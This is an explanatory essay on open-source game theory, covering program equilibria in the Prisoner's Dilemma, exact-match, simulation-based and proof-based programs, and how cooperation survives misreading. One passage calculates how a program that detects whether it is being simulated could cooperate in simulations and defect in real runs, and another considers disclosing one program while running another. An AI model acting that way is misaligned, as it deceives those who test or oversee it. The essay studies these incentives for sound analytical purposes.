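# Cooperation between programs that read each other imperfectly

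## Games between programs that read each other, and how the reading can fail

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses a move. The study of these games is called open-source game theory. Its best-known result concerns the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary theory predicts that both players defect. If the programs can read each other, some programs cooperate with each other and neither player has a reason to replace them. This result assumes that each program sees the other's code completely and without error. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong assumption, because players in most settings of practical interest have only partial access to one another. How much cooperation remains under imperfect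 reading depends on what goes wrong and on how the programs use what they read.

### The dilemma and the program game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating costs the player c = 1 and gives the other player b = 3. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

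| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector), so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone), although both players would prefer the 2 each from mutual cooperation. This argument assumes that the other player's action stays fixed when the first player switches, an assumption that the program game removes.

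In the program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The players receive the payoffs for the resulting pair of actions. Neither player can change their move after submission, so a program works as a commitment. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

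The simplest cooperative example is the exact-match program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Two players who both submit CliqueBot earn 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the deviator earns 0 if the new program defects or −1 if it cooperates, so neither player gains by deviating. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

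Several authors arrived at this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard (1988) described it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's article only as his own was about to go to press. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz presented it later. Howard showed how a program can contain its own text for comparison without circularity. His algorithm has two parts, a set of instructions and the same instructions repeated in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by a quoted copy of it. He supplied a working version in BASIC.

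Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games and other outcomes. He proved that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational, a result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomized, produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least the amount the others could hold that player to. In the proof, all players submit the same text, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs, the other players' programs punish that player.

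In the dilemma above, a player can always secure 0 by defecting, so any feasible pair of payoffs with neither below 0 can arise in equilibrium. For example, one player might always cooperate and the other only half the time, for payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The first player accepts this because the alternative is 0. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that they remain one no matter how much the programs can see of each other. Readable code therefore makes cooperation one of several possible equilibrium outcomes, and imperfect reading threatens only the cooperative equilibria.

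### When cooperating pays

Let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the player cooperates, and q the chance that the opponent cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating earns 3p − 1 on average and defecting earns 3q. In general terms, cooperating is at least as good when

b × (p − q) ≥ c.

The opponent's *responsiveness*, p − q, is how much its chance of cooperating rises if the player cooperates instead of defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when responsiveness is at least 1/3.

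The opponent's general level of cooperation does not affect the condition, because cooperating lowers a program's payoff by 1 whichever move the opponent makes. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time with everybody has a responsiveness of 0, and the best reply to it is to defect. Against an opponent that cooperates 40% of the time with cooperators and never with defectors, cooperating earns 0.2 and defecting earns nothing. Responsiveness is 0 in the ordinary one-shot game and 1 between two exact-match programs that read each other perfectly.

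Other payoff tables in the literature are easy to convert to these terms. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) adds 1 to every payoff above, which changes no incentive. Howard's table is equivalent to a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so its threshold is 1/2.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) derives a condition of the same form to explain why people cooperate in experiments. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, but that if he changes his mind, the other will notice with probability α and defect. Deviating therefore lowers the other's chance of cooperating from β to β(1 − α), a difference of αβ, so cooperation is rational if and only if αβb > c. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a player who is sure the other intends to cooperate needs a chance of detection above 1/3.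 If he thinks the other will cooperate only half the time, he needs a chance above 2/3. This result depends only on the player's beliefs about α and β, whereas a program equilibrium depends on the actual probabilities, because the programs are really run.

The comparison with 1/3 needs two refinements for programs. First, a program may cooperate only some of the time, in which case its player gives up only part of the payoff it would lose by always cooperating. The number to compare with 1/3 is then the rise in the opponent's rate of cooperation per unit rise in the player's own. Second, an equilibrium has to withstand every alternative program, including one written to look cooperative. The opponent's responsiveness should therefore be measured against the best-disguised defector, and it may be far lower than against an obvious one.

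### Ways in which reading fails

Exact matching can fail even when both programs read perfectly. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to his BASIC program produces a new type that recognises its own copies and defects against the original. Programs then cooperate within types but not across them, "although the differences between types are minute". Oesterheld calls the equilibrium brittle for this reason. LaVictoire and colleagues consider giving each program a list of acceptable opponents, but object that the programmers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other. In all these cases the program reads the opponent's code correctly but applies too narrow a rule to it. Imperfect reading is a separate problem and takes several forms.

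A program may receive a corrupted copy of its opponent's text, with some characters wrong but none missing. It may instead have a partial view, which gives accurate but limited information. Duclaux and colleagues mention an AI model that others can query without seeing its internal parameters, and agents that know only that they come from the same model family. A single similarity score for the two programs is another partial view. In the extreme case, the program receives no information about its opponent, and choosing a program reduces to choosing an action in the original dilemma.

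Some programs run the opponent's code instead of comparing its text. Such a program may record the wrong action from the simulation, or the simulated run may differ from the real one. The ε-grounded FairBot can make these errors because it cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

A program can also run out of computation before it can predict its opponent. Howard pointed out that two programs that simulate each other fall into an infinite regress, so the rules have to limit time or steps. Such a limit favours faster programs. He imagined a "superior" program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a slower program will do, while the slower program cannot do the same. DupocBot has a similar constraint, because it defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its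 opponent will cooperate, and such a proof may exist but be too long.

A program may not know whether the other side can see its code. LaVictoire and colleagues concede that read access to source code would be unusual even among artificial agents, and treat it as a limiting case of the information that agents normally have about each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld described a charity that might publish the code it uses to allocate its donations. It might instead deploy the system without disclosing anything, in which case the reasoning behind program equilibrium does not apply.

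These failures need different remedies. Reading a program's text several times averages out random misprints, but it can't recover important lines that the reader is never shown. More computing time helps a program search for a proof, but it doesn't help a player who doubts that anyone is reading its code.

### Graceful degradation and collapse

The literature has no agreed measure of how well cooperation withstands such errors. In the interview, Oesterheld agreed that a small, harmless change to a program should still leave both players with a decent payoff, and added that papers in the field mostly do not formalise this idea. For instance, it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% more often.

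Cooperation *degrades gracefully* if the loss is at most proportional to the error, so that at an error rate e each player still earns at least 2 − Ke for some fixed number K. It *collapses* if it disappears at every positive error rate, or as soon as the error rate passes some threshold.

The responsiveness condition produces thresholds of this kind. Suppose two programs cooperate unless they detect a defector, and each detects one with probability α. They earn 2 each whether α is 1 or 0.34, since neither defects and there is nothing to detect. But at α = 0.33, a player who switches to defection earns 3 × 0.67 = 2.01, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. The pair's earnings under error don't reveal this change, so the equilibrium has to be checked separately. The reverse can also happen, with earnings falling while the pair remains an equilibrium.

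### A thousand characters

The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from the literature. Suppose that two copies of the exact-match program, each 1,000 characters long, play each other, and that each has an independent 0.001 chance of misreading any given character of the other's text. Each program then makes one error on average. The probability that a program reads its opponent's text without error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, and the probability that both do is about 0.14. In about 46% of games, exactly one program finds a match, so it cooperates while the other defects.

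Each player earns 0.74 on average instead of 2. The pair is still an equilibrium, because a program with any other text would almost never pass for a match and would earn roughly 0. Whether this decline counts as graceful depends on the program's length. For very small error rates, the loss is about 2,000 times the error rate per character, and that multiplier grows with the length of the program. At 10,000 characters and the same error rate, an intact copy arrives in about one of every 22,000 games.

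The obvious remedy is to tolerate a few differences. The difficulty is a copy whose last line says "defect" where the original says "cooperate". If the programming language writes the two actions as the single letters D and C, this copy differs from the original in one character. The table compares what two genuine programs earn with what the defecting copy earns against a genuine one, as the number of permitted differences rises:

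| Differences permitted | Chance of accepting a genuine copy | Payoff to each genuine program | Payoff to the defecting copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.74 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

Permitting one difference doubles the payoff, and the defecting copy still does worse than the genuine program. With two permitted differences, the defecting copy does better, so the tolerant pair is no longer an equilibrium. With five, genuine copies almost always recognise each other, but they also almost always mistake defecting copies for genuine ones. Changing the one letter lowers the opponent's chance of cooperating by only about 0.003, while cooperation requires a drop of 1/3.

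Howard compared his self-recognising program to what evolutionary biologists call a "green-beard" gene, which would give its carriers a visible label and a tendency to help others with that label. Such a gene is vulnerable to mutants that grow the beard but do not help. Howard argued that his program escapes this problem because the label is the gene itself, but that holds only when the comparison requires an exact match. If it permits differences, a program can pass the comparison and still defect. Oesterheld recalled in the interview that something similar happened in an early tournament of programs that read each other's code. Many entries searched the opponent's text for particular words, and the winner, as he remembered it, contained such words and defected anyway.

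Counting the character differences between two programs gives a stray space the same weight as the letter that decides the action. A better comparison would ignore the space and require the letter to match. But that requires knowing which characters matter, and in all but simple programs this means working out what the program does.

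## The case for simulating the opponent

A program can find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's text and observing the resulting action, without knowing which characters of the text matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give two arguments for doing so. First, a program that simulates its opponents treats those that behave alike the same way, so a stray space or a reordered instruction does not break cooperation as it does between exact-match programs. Second, simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret. It may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run it.

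### A chance of cooperating outright

The simplest program of this kind simulates how the opponent's program would act against it, then copies that action. It works if one player submits it first and the other player then chooses a reply, because cooperating earns the second player 2 and defecting earns 0. It fails if both players submit it, because each program then simulates the other endlessly, which is the infinite regress that Howard pointed out.

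Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the regress by giving his ε-grounded FairBot a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent. When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the probability of k or more simulations is (1−ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. With ε = 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, and the probability of 100 or more is about 0.6%.

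The last run in the chain cooperates outright. The run that started it copies that move, and so does each earlier run, back to the real one. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty and earn 2 each, whatever the value of ε. The two programs need not share any text or even use the same ε. Oesterheld later showed that FairBot also cooperates with some programs that search for proofs.

To see whether the pair is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits some other program, which cooperates with FairBot with probability p. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the new program and observes cooperation with probability p. If the simulation is free of error, the player who deviated earns

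3(ε + (1−ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

FairBot's responsiveness is 1−ε, so it meets the required minimum of 1/3 when ε ≤ 2/3. In that range, no program earns more against FairBot than one that always cooperates. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 0.15, one that cooperates half the time earns about 1.08, and one that always cooperates earns 2.

This formula covers every program that halts against FairBot, because p is the only feature of the program that affects either player's payoff. A defector therefore gains nothing by copying the text of a cooperative program. The copy with a single changed letter could pass a tolerant text comparison, but against FairBot it earns the same 0.15 as an undisguised defector.

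However, FairBot can be exploited slightly, because it cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε and so loses ε on average in such a game. A player can make this loss as small as desired by choosing a smaller ε, but the chains of simulations then get longer.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. When Filan called this sad, Oesterheld answered that such an opponent may not be as naive as it looks. Its author might have chosen at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. A program that exploits the unconditional cooperator would then lose the other program's cooperation. He granted that in a real tournament, where many entrants have thought about the problem for ten minutes, exploiting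 unconditional cooperators would usually earn more. They are hard to identify, though, because a program would need to work out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected.

### Tit for tat in a one-shot game

Tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot does the same within a single game. Its outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and it copies the opponent's simulated action instead of a previous move.

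Oesterheld generalised this into a way to turn strategies for a repeated game into programs for the one-shot game. The ε-grounded πBot contains a policy π, which specifies an opening move and a response to each possible action by the opponent. With probability ε, the program plays the opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and plays π's response to the simulated action.

For example, π might respond to a defection by cooperating with probability g, the program's forgiveness. The program's responsiveness is then (1−ε)(1−g), so with ε = 0.05 it can forgive up to about 65% of defections before defecting becomes the opponent's better reply. Forgiveness is useful only when programs sometimes misread what they simulate.

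Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from. One is exploitability, or how much more the opponent can earn than the player. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses only the first round, by −1 to 3. FairBot loses by the same margin, but only when it cooperates outright, which it does in a fraction ε of games, so the average gap is 4ε. If each round of the repeated game has a chance ε of being the last, the average gap per round under tit for tat is also 4ε.

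The method can use only policies that respond to the opponent's latest action. It cannot express grim trigger, which defects forever after any defection, because that requires the whole history. It also cannot express win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because that requires the program's own last move. Obtaining more history requires more simulations, and the chain of simulations then no longer reliably ends.

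### Why a third player breaks the method

The obvious extension to three players has each program simulate both opponents unless it acts outright. Each run then starts 2(1−ε) further runs on average, so for small ε the runs multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2 the process halts with probability at most ε/(1−ε). With ε = 0.05 that is about 5%, so the programs never choose an action in roughly 19 games out of 20.

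Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, avoids this and is sometimes enough. In one three-player dilemma, each player either gives 1 to everybody, including themselves, or keeps 2. A program that copies the action of one randomly simulated opponent sustains cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/3. If one player starts to defect, each of the others defects with probability (1−ε)/(1+ε), because it may copy either the defector or the other player's response to the defector. The players don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone else.

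The method fails when punishment must target a particular player. In another of their examples, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to all three players and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can either do nothing or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 and observes a defection. Player 2 may have started it, or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection one level deeper in the simulation. Player 1 can't tell which from a single simulation, and if it fines the wrong player, the 3 goes to the player who started the defection.

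### Choosing the time step first

The 2024 construction lets a program simulate every other program and still halt. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and makes all its random choices by reading from this sequence. A program that simulates another can then choose which numbers the simulated program receives.

The program works as follows.

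1. It reads along the sequence to the first number below ε. If T numbers come before that one, the program is at time step T + 1.
2. If T is 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier time step. To place them at an earlier step, it removes numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it on.
4. It collects the simulated actions into a history and plays the response that its policy gives to that history.

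Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The program is at time step 4. It runs every program on the sequence starting at 0.02, which puts them at step 1, then on the sequence starting at 0.88, and then on the one starting at 0.31. It then uses these three rounds of simulated history to choose its action for the fourth.

Every simulated program that uses the same scheme stops at the same number, so simulations never nest more than T deep. This removes the runaway branching, although programs must store results to avoid repeating the same simulations many times. Policies such as grim trigger and win-stay, lose-switch can now use the full history.

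Cooper and colleagues first assume that all programs receive the same random sequence, as they would if a central party published it. The game then corresponds exactly to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1−ε, or equivalently one with discount factor 1−ε. They prove that if at most one program departs from the construction and the others all use the same ε, each player's expected payoff is ε times their expected total payoff in the repeated game.

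The factor ε arises because the programs' real actions are those of the final round. Round t is reached with probability (1−ε)^(t−1) and is the final one with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). Weighting each round's payoff by the probability of reaching that round gives the total for the repeated game. The payoff in the program game uses the probability that the round is final instead, which is ε times as large. In the running example, a player who always defects against grim trigger earns 3 in the first round and nothing later. By the theorem, that player's payoff in the program game is 3ε, the same as against FairBot.

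A folk theorem like Tennenholtz's follows for any number of players. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their individually rational minimum, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. With shared randomness, simulation therefore supports essentially all the payoffs that comparing texts does.

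In this setting, each program also has a private sequence of random numbers, and using it could make the program's actions unpredictable. The construction so marks any simulated action for which the program used its private numbers, and the equilibrium policies punish those actions. Filan doubted that players would naturally agree on this rule, since a player might reasonably think that its use of private randomness shouldn't concern anyone else. Oesterheld accepted the point and suggested that punishment may be unnecessary in games where private randomness does no harm.

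The players may not need a central party to publish the numbers. Each player could include a random string in their program, and the programs could combine the strings into one seed. No player can bias the seed if the others choose their strings uniformly at random. But a finite seed creates a last possible time step, and a program could safely defect at that step because it could not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, and leave the details to future work.

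### Three pirates without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, each program has to give its simulated opponents its own private random numbers. The simulations then show how often an opponent would take each action, but not which action it will take this time. The two programs may also observe different histories, so one may punish a player that appears to be cooperating in the other's history.

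Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer costs the pirate who hired him 1 piece if the others cooperate, and has no effect if somebody defects.

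With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Each program cooperates if the simulated history contains only cooperation, and hires a lawyer otherwise. All the programs have the same history, so either all of them hire lawyers or none do. A pirate who defects gains at most 4 if the defection first occurs in the real round, and loses at least 1 if it first occurs in an earlier, simulated round. The second case is (1−ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so no pirate gains on average by defecting when ε is at most 1/5.

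Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can profit from a program that reads the number just after the first one below ε and defects if that number is less than some q. The other programs simulate earlier time steps by removing numbers from the front of the sequence, but they never remove that number, so within any one program's simulations, pirate 1 defects either at every time step or at none. A program therefore detects the deviation with probability at most q, however many steps it simulates. Pirate 2's and pirate 3's programs detect it independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does.

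Take q = 3/4. If the others respond to a detected defection by hiring lawyers, both lawyers appear with probability 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise he averages 13, because he gets 14 when he defects and 10 when he does not, so his expected payoff is 10.75. If the others respond by defecting instead, he gets 14 whenever he defects, and 10 in the one case in 64 where nobody does, for an expected payoff of about 10.66. Mixing the two responses cannot bring him below 10.66. This is more than the 10 he gets when everyone cooperates, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

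The large value of q matters here. At q = 0.1, the threat of defecting in return would hold pirate 1 to about 8.7, because he would usually be cooperating when the others punished him. Shared randomness would also stop him. With ε = 0.05, the same program with q = 3/4 would earn about 9.4, because the lawyers would arrive in nearly every game in which he defected.

No other design based purely on simulation gets the pirates to cooperate, provided that their programs would still halt if an opponent started playing different actions. Cooper and colleagues define any program's time step as the depth of its simulations, and show that only programs that simulate more deeply can detect a defection at a given depth. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects from that depth onward. Defection in return cannot deter pirate 1, because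 he would still earn at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. Lawyers can deter him only if pirate 2's program reaches depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. By the same argument, pirate 2 can be deterred only if pirate 1's program reaches depth t + 2 with that probability, but t was the greatest depth it reaches with that probability.

This failure arises because a lawyer's effect depends on whether there is a second lawyer, so it matters whether punishments coincide. In some games, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everybody's payoff regardless of what the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough for the folk theorem in these games, except for payoffs that require coordinated random choices. The game in which player 1 redistributes money is of this type, and the new programs sustain cooperation there when ε is below 1/6. The running Prisoner's Dilemma is too,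 since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Two players can therefore still cooperate in that game without shared randomness.

Repeated sampling can compensate in some other games. Suppose player 1 has 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, doubling it to 6. Player 2 then either keeps all 6 or returns 4, the fair choice. If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4, player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and earn 2.25 on average, instead of the 2 it would get by always returning 4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return 4, player 2 cannot average more than 2, however often it cheats. This pair of programs can therefore sustain the fair outcome, which the time-step construction with private randomness cannot do. Player 2's program simulates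 nobody, so player 1 can run it repeatedly without starting a chain of simulations.

### What simulation assumes

The equilibria between time-step programs require more agreement among players than FairBot does. The exact link to a repeated game holds only if the programs use the same ε and read the random sequence the same way. Programs with different values of ε still halt against each other, but it is then hard to say what game they are playing, as Oesterheld told Filan.

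All these results assume that each player simulates the program the other player really uses. A player who discloses FairBot but runs a program that always defects earns 3 against a real FairBot, because simulating the disclosed program produces only cooperation. More accurate simulation does not help, because FairBot is simulating the wrong program.

Even with the right text, a simulated run must give the program no sign that it is simulated. A program that could recognise a real run could cooperate in every simulation and defect when the payoffs counted. In the construction of Cooper and colleagues, a program can work out how many time steps came before its own but not whether any come after, like a player in a repeated game who does not know which round is the last.

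We can use the running example's payoffs to calculate how well a program would have to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, though this calculation does not come from the literature. Suppose a program defects whenever it detects a cue that appears in a share d of real runs and a share f of simulated ones. FairBot then cooperates with probability 1 − (1−ε)f, and the program earns 2 + d − 3(1−ε)f. With ε = 0.05, the program earns more than it would by always cooperating if the cue is more than 2.85 times as common in real runs as in simulated ones. If the cue never appears in simulations, the program gains by defecting on it, however rarely it appears in real runs.

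## The case for proving what the opponent will do

A program can also work out what its opponent will do by proving a statement about the opponent's code, without running it. A proof covers every run of that code on a given input, so there is no simulated run for the opponent to recognise. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed this approach for idealised programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended it to proofs of limited length, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied how several such programs play each other. They argue that a program that cooperates only when it can prove its opponent will cooperate cannot be exploited, and can cooperate with programs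 whose code looks nothing like its own.

The central program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Earlier papers call it FairBot, but it differs from Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot. DupocBot checks each string of up to k characters to see whether it is a valid proof that the opponent's program cooperates when given DupocBot's text. The proofs use a fixed formal system that can express statements about programs in any programming language, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

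A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If DupocBot's system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it would first have to prove the false claim that the opponent will cooperate. So, unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, it loses nothing to an unconditional defector. Soundness also implies that if two DupocBots cooperate, they are in equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects against DupocBot earns 0 because DupocBot defects too, and a player who switches to a program that cooperates earns at most 2.

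### Why two DupocBots cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to run out. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted defection. LaVictoire and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first applying the theorem to this case, in an unpublished draft of 2012.

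Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" about some statement P, then it can also prove P. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove such conditionals only about statements it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to prove them about any statement.

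For two DupocBots, the programs' code makes the conditional true. Let J be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument below ignores the length limit for now.

1. If J has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the proof system can prove "if J has a proof, then J".
2. Formal systems of this kind can express sentences that refer to themselves. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
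3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of J, and by step 1 both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 shows that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 applies and both programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on the fact that both searches will find a proof if one exists. It does not follow one program's search into the other's and back again, so the regress never starts.

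The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When two CupodBots with a large k meet, "both programs defect" is the self-fulfilling statement, so they find a proof of it and earn 0 each, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot and never exploits anybody. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's.

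Even specialists find such outcomes hard to predict. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they state that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every opponent. If the program finds a proof of that statement, it defects, and the statement is then trivially true because the program does not cooperate. Since a proof of the statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that the program finds one whatever the opponent does.

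### Proofs of limited length

Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, while a program that has to choose a move must stop searching at some point. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) about programs with length limit k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some number,

□ₖ p(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy. The displayed condition holds because a proof of p(k) within the limit makes DupocBot cooperate.

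The theorem works because the proof that DupocBot needs grows much more slowly than the limit. The five steps above have the same form for every k, and only the number k takes longer to write (a trillion takes 40 binary digits). Step 3 adds more length because the system has to verify one of its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assume that this verification is at most a fixed multiple of the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues drop that assumption. For a concrete system, they prove that the verification's length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, and show that this bound is enough.

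They do not compute the threshold, and the proven bound allows it to be very large. Ignoring all constants, k overtakes the sixteenth power of its number of binary digits only at about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower. Running time also depends on search order. Trying strings alphabetically takes exponential time, but two DupocBots that happen to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

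The two programs need not be copies of each other. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, provided that the proof fits within a limit that grows with the length of the opponent's text. He proves that any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. LaVictoire and colleagues add that the two programs may use different programming languages and even different proof systems. An extra space in one program's text, which would make two exact-match programs defect against each other, makes no difference here.

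### Cooperation that DupocBot cannot prove

DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within its limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards players for writing intelligible programs, and they accept that DupocBot will defect against a cooperative program with tangled code. But DupocBot can also fail to verify that a very short, simple program will cooperate, even when it reads the program perfectly.

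Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues prove this for every k in their own proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's text produces CupodBot, and in their system the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the swap turns such a proof into the one CupodBot searches for, that DupocBot defects. Either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect despite a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. So both fail and each program plays its default, with payoffs of 3 for DupocBot and −1 for CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had recognized that the symmetry argument was incomplete because an ordinary proof checker does not treat the two words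 alike. Duclaux and colleagues solved this with an axiom that assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to the two actions without fixing which gets which.

CupodBot's cooperation here is true but has no proof within the limit, because it depends on CupodBot's own search finding nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that such a search failed can take more characters than the search's limit. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So its search fails and it defects. If a proof of at most k characters could always certify that a search up to length k had failed, one such proof would show that this program defects, and the search would have found it. Some certificates must therefore be longer than k characters.

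This affects programs that cooperate by default and test for exceptions. One example in the same paper searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's. It defects only against CupodBot, so it always cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within k characters that the other program's search of length k finds nothing. Whether it can depends on an open question in logic, namely how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must grow at least as fast as some power of n, but no one knows whether a length of about n is enough. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, 9 depend on this question.

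PrudentBot, the best-known improvement on DupocBot, faces the same obstacle. LaVictoire and colleagues, who designed it, object that DupocBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. The second proof often has to show that the opponent's own search fails. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot can use a stronger proof system for this, adding the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues observe that with limited searches, no stronger system helps, and only raising the limit does. They construct a PrudentBot with limited searches, but whether it earns 2 or 0 against DupocBot, or against its own copy, depends on the open question about consistency proofs.

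### A true statement about the wrong program

In all these cases DupocBot errs on the side of defection, so it may miss a chance to cooperate but never loses 1 to a defector. Misreading removes that protection, because DupocBot's proof checker evaluates statements about whatever program is defined by the text it receives. Soundness guarantees that what DupocBot proves is true of that program, but not that the program is the opponent's.

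Suppose the opponent's entire program is "return D", and one misprint turns DupocBot's copy into "return C". DupocBot easily and correctly proves that the program in its copy cooperates, so it cooperates too. The real program defects, so DupocBot gets −1 and the defector gets 3. If this misprint has probability η, the defector earns 3η on average and DupocBot loses η. DupocBot's loss is thus proportional to the probability of the misprint, and is the same size as the loss the ε-grounded FairBot has by design.

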